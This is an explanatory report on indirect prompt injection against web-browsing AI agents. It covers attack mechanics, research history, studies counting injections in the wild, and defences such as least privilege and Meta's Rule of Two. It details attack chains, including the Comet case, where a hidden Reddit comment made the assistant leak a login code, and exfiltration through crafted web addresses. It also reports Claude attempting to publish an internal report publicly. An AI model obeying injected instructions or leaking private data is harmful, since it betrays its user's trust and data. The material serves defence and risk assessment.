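# Prompt injection and untrusted web content in AI agents that search the web

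## How an agent reads the web, and how prompt injection works

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search, open pages and take actions towards a goal. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one step to the next and makes plans. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where the agent will read it, and the model obeys that text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. The attacker only needs to get the text onto a page that the agent is likely to open, which can be done without a password or any contact with the agent's user.

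### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a quiet hotel in Ghent for under 150 euros a night. The program around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model can use to produce its next output. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.

The model first outputs a search call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and a query. The model does not access the internet directly. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the company's servers run searches for Claude models and add the results to the context, each with an address, a title, a date and some content. The model then runs again on the longer context. It may search again (one to three searches are typical for a single fact, ten or more for a comparison) or open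 one of the pages.

If the agent opens a hotel's own page with the tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, it retrieves the full text. An average page is about 2,500 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words a model takes in. After five hotel pages, the context contains about 12,500 tokens written by strangers, compared with perhaps twenty in the user's question.

The page describes the rooms and the breakfast, but its owner has also added a sentence asking AI assistants to rank this hotel first. A human visitor may never notice it, since text can be invisible in a browser and still reach the model. The model then runs again on everything gathered so far and produces the next action. It may still compare the hotels on their merits, but if the injection works, it ranks this hotel first, and an agent with a booking tool may go on to reserve a room there.

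The user might not find out. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports on StakeBench, a test of two shopping agents. The test's designers describe a failure in which the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation but a competing seller loses out. Search results also count as input in later turns of the conversation, so the owner's sentence can still be in the context when the user moves on to asking about restaurants.

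Other suppliers' agents follow the same pattern. *OpenAI GPT OSS*, a guide from the search company You.com, lists search, open and find as the three functions of the browser tool for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Newer versions of Anthropic's tools also have the model write code to filter the results before they enter the context. This filtering is meant to save tokens by dropping irrelevant material, but a sentence about how to rank hotels could easily pass for relevant.

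### Why instructions and page text arrive as one sequence

Developers work with a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, often with special control tokens to mark where one speaker stops and another begins. The model responds by continuing the sequence, as it was trained to do.

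A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, point out that a standard model has only one embedding per token, so the word "rank" starts out as the same numbers whether the user or the hotel's owner typed it. During training, the model has to learn to tell from context whether to act on the word or merely process it.

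A model can use control tokens and a passage's position in the sequence as clues to who is speaking, but it can misinterpret them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker largely by how a text sounds, even when its role label indicates a different speaker.

Anyone who can add text to a web page, including someone who leaves a hotel review, can put text into the context of an agent that reads the page. Filters can't neutralize an injected instruction by removing dangerous characters, because the instruction consists of ordinary words. Telling the model in the prompt to distrust web pages gives it another clue about which instructions to follow, but doesn't prevent it from following injected ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters,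 role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the user of an application overrides the developer's instructions to the model, for instance by getting a translation service to write something other than a translation. The victim is usually the developer. In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the agent will retrieve for someone else. The victim is generally the user, who made an ordinary request.

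Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. An attacker can combine it with injection, but the two are separate problems, and confusing them leads to a false sense of safety. The hotel owner's sentence is an indirect injection and involves no jailbreak. Ranking hotels is an acceptable task, but the request came from the hotel owner rather than the user, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still follow it. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

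### From a translation prompt to Bing Chat

By Rijo's account, the security company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It became widely known that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, followed instructions contained in text it had been asked to translate, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) argued that it was a form of security exploit, because companies were already building products by adding users' text to their own prompts.

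These early cases were direct prompt injections. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on three kinds of system.

For some of their demonstrations, they built mock applications on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The applications had tools to search, open web addresses, handle email and store notes, but every tool returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real website or mailbox. Injected instructions caused an assistant to forward the attack to the user's email contacts, fetch new instructions from a simulated attacker's server, and save part of the attack in its long-term notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to consult those notes, and then it followed the injected instructions again.

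The team tested Bing Chat, a real Microsoft search product running on GPT-4. They placed text in web pages on their own computers and opened the pages in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the current page from a sidebar. The assistant then tried to get users to reveal their names, passed on a phishing offer, and gave wrong or slanted summaries of search results. It often kept doing this for the rest of the conversation. Instructions in a software package could also influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggested to programmers, but much less so inside larger programs.

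The paper gives examples but no success rates, so it shows what could happen but not how often. The Bing tests also skipped the search step, since the page was already open in the browser. Microsoft said in its reply, quoted in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, that the technique worked only in a preview version of Edge. Those products have long since changed. The lasting finding is that text the chat window would have blocked got through when it came from a web page.

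### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types as a user name into a command, a malicious visitor can type something that the database runs as a further command, such as one that deletes the table of users.

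Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the user name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever it contains. In September 2022, Willison hoped language models could also have one slot for instructions and another for data, but had no idea how feasible this was. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection. In an April 2023 update, he called "parameterized prompts" extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

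The fullest statement of this view is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it mainly for security professionals who assume they have seen this problem before. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training, labelling and detection all impose a distinction between commands and data that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have the complete fix that SQL injection has.

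David C instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a component into using privileges that the outsider lacks. The hotel's owner, for example, cannot charge the user's credit card, but may be able to trick the user's agent into doing so. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in this account a language model is inherently confusable, so the organisation that deploys it has to manage the remaining risk. If the organisation cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

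A mathematical version of the argument appeared six months later. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well any method could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error is

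error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they are distributed identically, which leaves a coin toss, and 1 if they never overlap, which is the only case without errors. For the raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since words like "the" and "you" occur in instructions and web pages alike. The proof goes on to show that untrusted text enters the same sums from which the model computes its decisions about tools. Training can cover only finitely many examples, and there are endless ways to encode the same content. So no measure that works purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

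This theorem relies on an assumption that the overlap also exists in the model's deeper layers, where decisions take shape. Pant and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to attacks that have worked in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often a model would fail, so a model that failed once in a million pages would be consistent with it. It also understates the difficulty. It shows that a model can't be guaranteed to make the same decisions about tools when the same content appears in a different encoding, but even a model that always did so could still obey every plainly worded injected instruction. Someone approving an agent can still conclude that a supplier who promises to stop prompt injection inside a standard model cannot guarantee it.

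### Who thinks the gap can close

OpenAI has argued for using training to defend against prompt injection. In 2023 it introduced a message format that marked the source of each piece of text. Its developers wrote, in a passage that Vice quoted, that this gave them a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) attributed much of the weakness to models often giving a developer's text no more priority than text from strangers. OpenAI now trains its models to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, user messages and tool output, in that order, and to ignore malicious instructions in tool output. Rijo calls the ranking "a preference, not a partition", which seems fair. A strong preference is still useful, and its strength varies considerably between models.

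Zverev and colleagues change the model's architecture instead, which they describe as a path towards a principled solution. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that "rank" in a web page and "rank" in an instruction start out as different numbers. Data must be marked as such beforehand, and a web agent's software can do this because it fetched the page. In tests on open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, without any training against attacks, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the injected instruction asked) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The owner of a hotel page cannot forge the rotation, but some attacks still succeed because nothing in the design prevents the model from acting on rotated text.

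The third camp accepts that the model will sometimes obey instructions on a page, and tries to limit what can happen next. Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem any system in which a separate mechanism, outside the model's control, decides whether a tool may run. David C likewise prioritizes ordinary, predictable software checks over attempts to keep bad content out, and recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a hotel's page would then have no more access to the user's card than the hotel has.

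This is the most convincing of the three for actions, such as payments, which a check on tools can block. The same check cannot detect a manipulated ranking, because the user asked the model to produce a ranking from those pages.

### Five ways retrieved content can harm

The effects of hostile instructions range from a small change in a ranking to a data leak, in which the agent sends private information to someone not entitled to it. Anthropic warns of data leaks wherever its fetch tool handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. The effects can also be delayed. Chu describes a document from a routine web search that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later.

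Outdated instructions on a web page can mislead an agent even when there is no attacker. A hotel's page may still tell guests to confirm late arrivals at an email address that nobody reads any more, and an agent that follows this advice leaves its user locked out. The agent may also be reading an old copy of a page that the hotel has since corrected, because Anthropic's fetch tool stores pages for reuse and does not always return the latest version.

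False claims on a web page can mislead an agent without instructing it to do anything. If a page advertises free cancellation but the hotel charges for it, a model that ignores every injected instruction can still repeat the false claim to the user. Defences against prompt injection do not prevent this, because the model is correctly treating the page as data.

An agent that writes programs can also install unsafe software. If a user asks it to track room prices, it may search a public registry for a package (a ready-made piece of software) and install one that a criminal put there. The harmful instructions then run on the user's computer as ordinary code, so the model's ability to tell instructions from data no longer protects the user.

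Reliance on a supplier builds up more slowly. Anthropic encrypts the content of the search results it sends to customers, who must send it back unchanged to continue the conversation. Customers can see addresses, titles, dates and short quoted passages, but they cannot check the rest of what the model read or give it to a competitor's model. Developers can also depend on a supplier when a model's weights are public. For example, the gpt-oss browser tool sends its searches to You.com unless the developer chooses another service.

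## Estimating how often an agent will meet hostile pages

The largest attempt to count injected instructions on the web is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026). It reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. At that rate, an agent that reads 1,000 random pages a day would meet about three affected pages a year. This estimate could be too high or too low, because agents don't read pages at random and many of these injections pose little threat to an agent's user.

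### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The team used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This portion covered 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.com). Running a language model over every page would have taken too much computing power, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They gathered the phrases from earlier research and published attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to catch variations.

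The search returned 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, because tutorials, code examples and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped matches that shared wording and placement, labelled whole groups where they could, and read the rest one by one. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model, rather than quoting or explaining one. However, they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, because a normal header would not contain such a phrase.

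To find more examples, the team also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that find internet-connected machines by scanning IP addresses. These queries brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They returned only pages that matched a phrase, so they can't help estimate a rate.

Copies of 54 templates make up 95% of the collection. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. A filter that recognised these templates would catch nearly everything in the collection, but it would not stop an attacker who wrote something new.

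Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows below overlap.

| Purpose | Typical request | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | Output random numbers or endless nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protecting content | Do not reuse this material or train on it | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Detecting AI bots | Include a telltale phrase in a reply or form | 3,096 | 2,356 |
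| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promotion | Recommend a product, cite this page, favour a job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Data theft | Reveal hidden instructions or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

Promotion and data theft are the purposes most clearly directed against an agent's user, and together they make up about a tenth of the collection. The disruption group also includes 157 injections with destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database, which could do real damage if an agent with the necessary access obeyed them.

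Much of the rest reflects a dispute between site owners and companies that scrape their pages. Site owners placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 18% came from people who supply content to someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and under 2% came from comments and similar posts. The dispute can still affect users, because an agent that obeys a request for random numbers returns a useless answer regardless of whom the site owner was targeting.

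About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, mostly because they were in places a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the page's code and descriptions written for search engines. Headers alone contained about half of the collected injections. If an agent's fetch tool passes on only a page's text, the agent never receives the headers, and the Common Crawl count for that agent falls by about 45%.

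Many pages with injections in October 2025 had carried them for a long time. The team checked older copies in the Internet Archive and found an injection in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. This method misses injections that had been removed before October 2025. Of 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, about a third had disappeared by January 2026, in some cases because a job listing had closed, so anyone who keeps a list of known bad pages would have to update it constantly.

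### Three encounters a year

The base rate is a simple product:

encounters per year = pages read per day × 365 × share of pages affected

At a rate of 9,676 affected pages in 1.2 billion, an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would meet about 2.9 affected pages a year. A personal agent that reads 20 pages a day would meet one in about 17 years. A company whose 1,000 employees each run such an agent would meet about 59 a year, so an organisation should make the estimate for all its agents together.

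Encounters are much rarer if we count only the more worrying purposes. Promotional text appears on about 11% of the affected pages, so an agent reading 1,000 pages a day would meet it roughly once in three years. Attempted data theft appears on 10 of the 11,722 pages, so the agent would meet it about once in 400 years. Both estimates depend on the proportions in the wider collection also holding in Common Crawl, and ten pages are far too few for a precise estimate. An agent may also read an injection without obeying it. In the team's tests, the most easily fooled group of models obeyed at most 8% of injections. At that rate, an agent that met three injections a year would obey one about every four years.

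The average describes few real agents well because all 9,676 affected pages are on only 285 hosts. In the wider collection, a single template accounts for 1,463 pages on two hosts. An agent that never visits such a host will meet fewer injections than the formula predicts, while one that crawls the whole site could meet hundreds in an afternoon.

How often an agent meets hostile pages also depends on its task. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of such pages among the 10,000 most popular domains and a concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites should meet fewer than average. Job listings, shopping and web hosting had higher rates, even on some popular sites, while banking and air travel had comparatively low ones. A recruiting agent therefore probably runs a higher risk than one that compares flights.

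A developer can get a more relevant estimate by running the same kind of phrase search over the pages the agent has opened. Someone would have to check the matches by hand, since an agent that researches computer security will open many pages that discuss prompt injection without attempting it.

### Pages built for agents to find

Attackers have reason to place their pages where agents are likely to find them, rather than at random. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns whose operators first worked to raise their pages' search rankings so that agents would visit them.

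One site, run by criminals, posed as the documentation for a Python library. They filled it with terms that developers or their agents would search for when installing the library or fixing an error. Text hidden from human readers presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error. The site accepted payment by card or cryptocurrency and showed the same options to human developers, so the criminals could earn money even if the site deceived no agents.

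The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used a similar-looking address. Its hidden text described the fake as the official site and included a request for AI models to rank it first. An agent that complied might send its user to a fraudulent site, though it would not lose money itself.

Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment, with no spending limit and no real money. On four models, the agent paid for the fake licence. Two models judged the fake DeBank site genuine in at least one set-up, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison. The test shows that pages already on the web could get some current models to pay, but not that any real user's agent has done so. The cryptocurrency account on the fake documentation site had received payments,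 but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

The web-wide rate of eight pages per million is irrelevant to an agent trying to install that library, because the hostile page was at the top of the results. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand of an agent's coding searches leads it to a planted page. An agent that runs 50 such searches a day would meet about 18 planted pages a year. A handful of highly ranked pages could cause all of those encounters while barely changing the web-wide rate.

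The security company Palo Alto Networks found other targeted pages in data collected through its products. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the company's research team, Unit 42, presents twelve cases. One page was designed to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker's account on a payment service. Another advertised supposed military glasses and contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. The team had seen no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use.

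Unit 42 breaks its detections down by purpose, with irrelevant output at 28.6%, data destruction at 14.2% and getting past content checks at 9.5%. It doesn't say how many pages it examined, so readers can't turn these shares into a rate. Text in plain view made up 37.8% of Unit 42's delivery methods, whereas in the archive study Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible injections among 15,387. Part of the gap must come from the thousands of header injections in the archive study, and the two studies also drew their pages from different sources. A developer who relied on removing hidden text would still let through a large share of the injections Unit 42 saw.

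The companies' cases also can't simply be added up, because one domain, styled as a blog for runners, appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's reports.

### What the scans miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because Common Crawl contains little from behind login pages, which leaves out most social media. This gap matters most for the agents with the greatest access, since an agent that works inside a user's accounts spends much of its time reading messages and posts that no public archive holds.

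A phrase search also finds only the phrases on its list. It might well miss the hotel owner in Ghent's polite request that AI assistants rank the hotel first, since the request needn't mention earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but a search for phrases about replacing tasks will find mostly those, so the true proportion of subtle injections is unknown. The search could also miss text in other languages, disguised wording and anything inside an image.

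Some hostile pages may look harmless in the archive. A site owner who can recognise an AI agent can send it a different page from the one sent to Common Crawl's crawler or a human visitor. Unit 42 also found text that a script assembled in the browser after the page loaded, which a search of the page's original code could miss.

Google also scanned Common Crawl, in a study published in April 2026, but removed false alarms differently. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, had Google's language model Gemini judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests for AI summaries to include helpful context, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

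Google's researchers found few attempts to steal data, and their example came from a site owner running an experiment. This agrees with the archive study's count of 13 attempted data thefts, although both studies drew on the same archive and would miss anything it didn't capture. Google's researchers also found some sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine, but thought these unlikely to work. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

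Google also scanned several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, malicious cases would triple in a year. However, Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and three months is a short period for projecting a trend. The increase is still a reason to treat the October 2025 rate as out of date, and probably too low for malicious pages.

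The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. The archive study offers a more ordinary explanation for at least some of the repetition, since site owners who want to deter AI crawlers also reuse one another's text.

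### First in the ranking, with few recorded incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software risks, released a new list for applications built on language models in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes the list as grounded in thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in the two previous editions. However, Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

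The mismatch arises from how OWASP compiles the list. According to the security company Invicti (2026), OWASP analysed incidents for the first time in this edition, but the ranking is still based mainly on a vote among practitioners. Coker quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or usually failed, and the public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Other causes could also lower the count. A shopper who gets an acceptable but manipulated recommendation has nothing to report. When an injection leads to a data leak, the victim may notice and record only the leak. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second, as a separate risk, and the vote and the incidents agree closely on it.

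The ranking also covers more than someone approving a web agent needs to consider. OWASP's definition includes input from legitimate users as well as attackers, so the vote reflects concern about ordinary chatbots too. Misinformation ranks seventh overall but is among the leading risks by number of incidents. For an agent that only answers questions from public pages, errors may well cause more trouble than injected instructions.

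Incident records can also overstate the harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary of the two campaigns Zscaler reported. The summary lists financial losses among the results, but Zscaler documents agent payments only in its own tests. A buyer who counts such entries without reading the original reports could mistake a test result for a real theft.

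Injected instructions are already on the public web, so an organisation whose agents open millions of pages a year should expect to meet them. Most of those that researchers have found are crude, and nobody has shown that they regularly cause serious losses. Still, estimates of how often an agent will meet them are too uncertain to justify giving it dangerous powers. If an agent can only summarise public pages, a tenfold error in the encounter rate might mean a few more spoiled answers, but if it can pay, send email or delete files, a single successful page could do more harm than all the agent's past work was worth. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get through, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

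## Deciding what the agent may read, do and send

Whoever approves an agent can list everything it can read, everything it can change and every way it can send data out, then use that list to estimate in advance how much damage a successful injection could do.

### Listing an agent's access

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary software security. A source is a way for outsiders to influence the system, such as a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attacker needs both, so an approver can check which sources could lead to which sinks.

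For an agent that looks for a hotel in Ghent, the sources are search results, hotel pages and guests' reviews. The sinks include the booking form, the user's card and every web address the agent opens, because opening an address sends information to whoever runs the site. The list should also include the private data the agent can access, such as travel dates, a home address and past conversations.

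Tool descriptions don't list everything an agent can access, because an agent also inherits access from the place where it runs. The agent described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) clicks and types in the user's browser, with the same accounts and data as the user. An agent with a terminal can often read any password stored on the machine. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a test of Google's coding tool Antigravity, which by default refused to open certain files, but the model read one of them through the terminal. An approver should therefore record what the account or machine permits, regardless of what each tool is meant to do.

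The next step is to remove any access the agent's task doesn't require, following the principle of least privilege. An agent comparing hotels doesn't need a payment card, and one that books a room can use a card with a low limit. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials that work only on test accounts with strict spending limits. OpenAI compares agents to customer service staff, whose software caps the refunds they can give no matter how persuasive the customer is.

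### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are much more dangerous together than apart: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

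Willison advises users to avoid combining web access, access to private files and the ability to send data out in one agent, rather than rely on products that detect attacks. A product that catches 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent that can't read the web or the user's files loses most of its value. Users can also combine all three by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to add a mail tool to an agent that already browses, so someone should check for the combination again whenever a user connects a new tool.

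Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

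Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a booking or an account setting. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

An agent may change its pair of properties during a session if the order is safe. In Meta's example, the agent first researches on the open web with no private data (A and C). It then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Any hostile text is still in the context, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads.

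The two rules give similar results for three common agents:

| | Search-only assistant | Browser agent logged in to the user's accounts | Coding agent with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Search results, web pages | Any page, message or comment it opens | Online documentation, packages, bug reports |
| Private data | The conversation, any memory or uploaded files | Everything in those accounts | Source code, stored passwords and keys |
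| Ways to send or change | Addresses it opens, links and images in its answers | The same, plus forms, posts, emails and purchases | Any command, including uploads and deletions |
| Lethal trifecta | Complete if it has private data and opens live pages | Complete | Complete if it has secrets and a network connection |
| Rule of Two | Remove memory and files, or read stored copies of pages | Log out, or require approval for actions | Remove secrets, or cut the network and work on a copy |

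People tend to underestimate the risk from search-only assistants. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and opens live pages meets all three of Willison's conditions, even if it has no tool for sending messages.

Meta gives two designs for the browser agent. A research agent can fill in forms and visit any address, but runs in an isolated browser without the user's logged-in sessions. A travel assistant has access to the user's private information, but needs confirmation for every reservation or deposit and can't visit addresses it constructed itself.

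The coding agent in Meta's example can access and change production systems, so it must not read untrusted material. Its developers filter what enters its context by author. This is hard to combine with web search, because an agent that looks up an error message will read strangers' answers. An agent that searches the web is safer if it runs on a disposable machine with a copy of the code and no keys, and a person reviews its changes before they reach the real system.

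### Harm that both rules allow

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can also do harm without leaking any data, for example by obeying an order to delete a database. In his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it accounts for such changes.

Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, provided the agent had no access to anything sensitive. Willison soon objected, in a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, that this combination can still do harm. For example, a research agent with no private data could send a hotel fifty false booking requests. He saw no easy fix, because an exception for this combination would complicate Meta's rule.

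An agent can leak private data without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the attempt. This near miss required only private data and a way to send it out, a combination both rules allow. Meta says its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

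Neither rule protects the answer itself from manipulation. Meta counts misinformation among the less serious results of injection, which is reasonable for someone planning a weekend in Ghent but less so for a company choosing a supplier on an agent's advice.

The limit of one session also assumes that a new session starts clean, which isn't true if an earlier injection has corrupted the agent's long-term memory. Under either rule, it is safer to treat sessions that share a memory as one session.

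### The Comet case

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. In August 2025, a flaw in Comet, an agentic browser from the search company Perplexity, showed how much access a simple request could put at risk. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw in *Agentic Browser Security* for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own browsing agent.

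In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained hidden instructions. With no further action from the user, the assistant read the email address on the user's Perplexity account page, triggered a one-time login code, found the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

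Comet passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request. The damage, though, came from access that summarizing the page didn't require. The assistant could open other sites, was logged in to Gmail and Perplexity as the user, and could post publicly. The browser's usual barriers between websites didn't help, because the assistant acted with the user's access on each site. If it had been logged out, it would have reached a login page instead of the user's mail. If the summary button had given the model no browsing tools, the attack could only have produced a bad summary.

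Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. A retest on 28 July showed the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the vulnerability appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account, by Chaikin and Sahib, on 20 August. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe what Perplexity changed, so other developers can't judge or copy the fix. They also report no real victims.

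They recommend separating user instructions from page content, checking each proposed action against the user's request, asking the user before sensitive steps, and keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. They give sending an email as an example of a sensitive step. But in their demonstration the agent read an email and posted a comment, so asking the user only before sending email wouldn't have stopped it. The list of sensitive steps should also include opening private accounts and publishing anything.

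Chaikin and Sahib's later post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported flaws in other AI browsers too and called the problem systemic. Reports from 2026 support that view. In the “BioShocking” test by the security company LayerX, all six AI browsers and extensions sent a user's test credentials to the attacker, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that xAI's assistant, Grok, leaked users' chats in another researcher's test and was still doing so in August, two months after xAI was notified.

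### How opening a link can leak data

When a browser or agent opens a page, it sends the page's full address to the server, which commonly records it. The address can contain data as well as a destination. OpenAI gives the harmless example of a car search link that includes the user's home city so that the results are local. The search company learns where the user lives as soon as the page loads.

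An attacker can steal private data by getting an agent to open a web address on the attacker's site that contains the data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the attacker can then read the data in the server's log. The agent doesn't have to write a message or fill in a form. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background while an image or link preview loads.

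Messages to the user can also leak data. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in such an email could leak data when the user opened it. Before treating messages to the user as harmless, an approver should therefore check whether they can load anything from outside.

### Restricting addresses

A developer can limit the agent to a list of trusted sites. This helps, but OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the final destination. An attacker may also be able to receive data through a trusted site. Willison describes leaks in three products whose default lists made this possible. Anthropic's list allowed a service where an attacker could hold an account, Google's allowed a service for logging requests, and Salesforce's allowed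 an expired domain that anyone could buy. For each site on the list, the developer needs to know who can receive data there, as well as whether its pages are trustworthy.

Another control limits the agent to web addresses from certain sources. Claude's fetch tool was meant to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned, so that the model couldn't compose one containing private data. But it also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links. As a result, Claude can't go from a hotel's home page to its list of rooms unless the user or the search tool supplies that address.

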